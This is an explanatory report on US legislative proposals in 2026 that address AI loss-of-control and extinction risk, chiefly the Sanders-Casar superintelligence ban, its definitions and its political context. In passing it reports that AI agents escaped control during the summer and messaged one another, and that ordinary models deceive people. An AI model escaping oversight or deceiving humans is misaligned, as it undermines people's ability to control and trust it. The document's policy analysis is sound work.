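| Proposal | How it describes the danger | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Loss of control, among other dangers | 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss-of-control scenarios and other incidents | July 2026 |
| Thune and Klobuchar's bill | No published text by mid-September; Cruz spoke of "catastrophic risks" | Thune discussed it in July 2026 |
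| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence and the "disempowerment of humanity" | Announced on 3 September 2026 |
| Senator Ruben Gallego's AI select committee | No definition needed | September 2026, after Coxon's post |

The Senate majority leader, John Thune, had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while", and it builds on a bill from the previous Congress. The report that LaCasse relayed in September largely credits Coxon for negotiations among three senators. If these are the talks between Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz, Coxon can at most have sped them up.

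Lawmakers had also shown some earlier interest in extinction. In April 2026, members of a House subcommittee discussed AI-related fake pornography and chatbots handling government data before turning to fears of "destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026).

Coxon's warning therefore mainly drew attention to texts that other people had already written, mostly in official terms. Ted Lieu could respond by promoting his kill-switch bill the same week. In 2023, Orpheus had met worried staffers but had no bill to offer them. Speaking plainly about extinction seems to be more useful when someone else has already put the concern into official terms, although the drafters still needed a warning to get their colleagues' attention.

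### The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence

The bill that most closely addresses what Coxon feared, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also came before his post. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September, five days before he resigned, and published it on 23 September. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cites the summer's escapes as a reason for the bill and quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another. It also notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards proved inadequate.

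According to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban two kinds of AI system. One matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The other could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. The bill would pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

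The summary never uses the word "extinction". The definition reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) comes closer to it, covering the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Even sponsors who spoke openly about the future of humanity had to describe the danger in terms of capabilities that an official could test for.

The translation keeps much of the original meaning: the AI itself is the source of the danger, humanity as a whole is at risk, and the ban applies during development. A permanent ban also makes more sense than a safety standard if nobody knows how to control such a system. The summary does not mention irreversibility, but few people would expect humanity to recover easily from being disempowered.

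The bill's definitions are its weak point. AI models already outperform most people at mathematics, programming and many other tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that some products on sale are superintelligent. In November the magazine *Reason* warned in a headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Researchers have already found deception in ordinary models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but its wording might cover more systems than its sponsors want.

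Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, as saying the current path would most likely lead to an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In November his organisation joined the much blunter Californian lawsuit against the AI companies. The same campaigners may prefer different wording, and even different remedies, in Congress and in court.

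### What had become law by December

None of the bills in the table had become law by early December 2026. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. When Coxon resigned, the House had only four more working days before the midterm elections, and Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. Solender found many Democrats talking about AI as something to work on in 2027, if they won a majority. Coxon's warning had produced statements, proposals and more support for existing bills, all of which are low on the scale of official uptake.

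Nor can the warning take all the credit for those. Legislators were responding to at least four other things at the same time:

- The summer's escapes had already led to letters and investigations, and to the announcement of the superintelligence ban.
- OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all wanted more government oversight, so a member of Congress could support regulation without seeming hostile to the industry.
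- Candidates were about to face voters. Democrats could use the subject to accuse Republicans of doing nothing, as Representative Joe Morelle did.
- Americans were already turning against AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes. These are the nearer harms that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about.

Company leaders' warnings had also appeared in legislation before the summer. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Musk's "AI nightmares" and Amodei's support for trying to slow down. The proposed remedy was to stop building data centres, which ControlAI refuses to support. A blunt warning can therefore lead to a remedy that the people who gave it did not want.

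The timing still suggests that Coxon had some effect of his own. The escapes had been public for about seven weeks, and many members who had not commented on them spoke up within days of his post. He told people what the incidents might lead to, and the incidents probably made his warning believable.

Sanders has since called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause and a ban, in an early December speech reported by *Newsweek*. Casar told an interviewer in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress, according to *Reason*. The narrower ban would be easier to define than a ban on any AI as capable as a person, and it would still apply inside laboratories. But AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it, so the drafters would have to decide how little a person can contribute before an AI system counts as improving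 itself.
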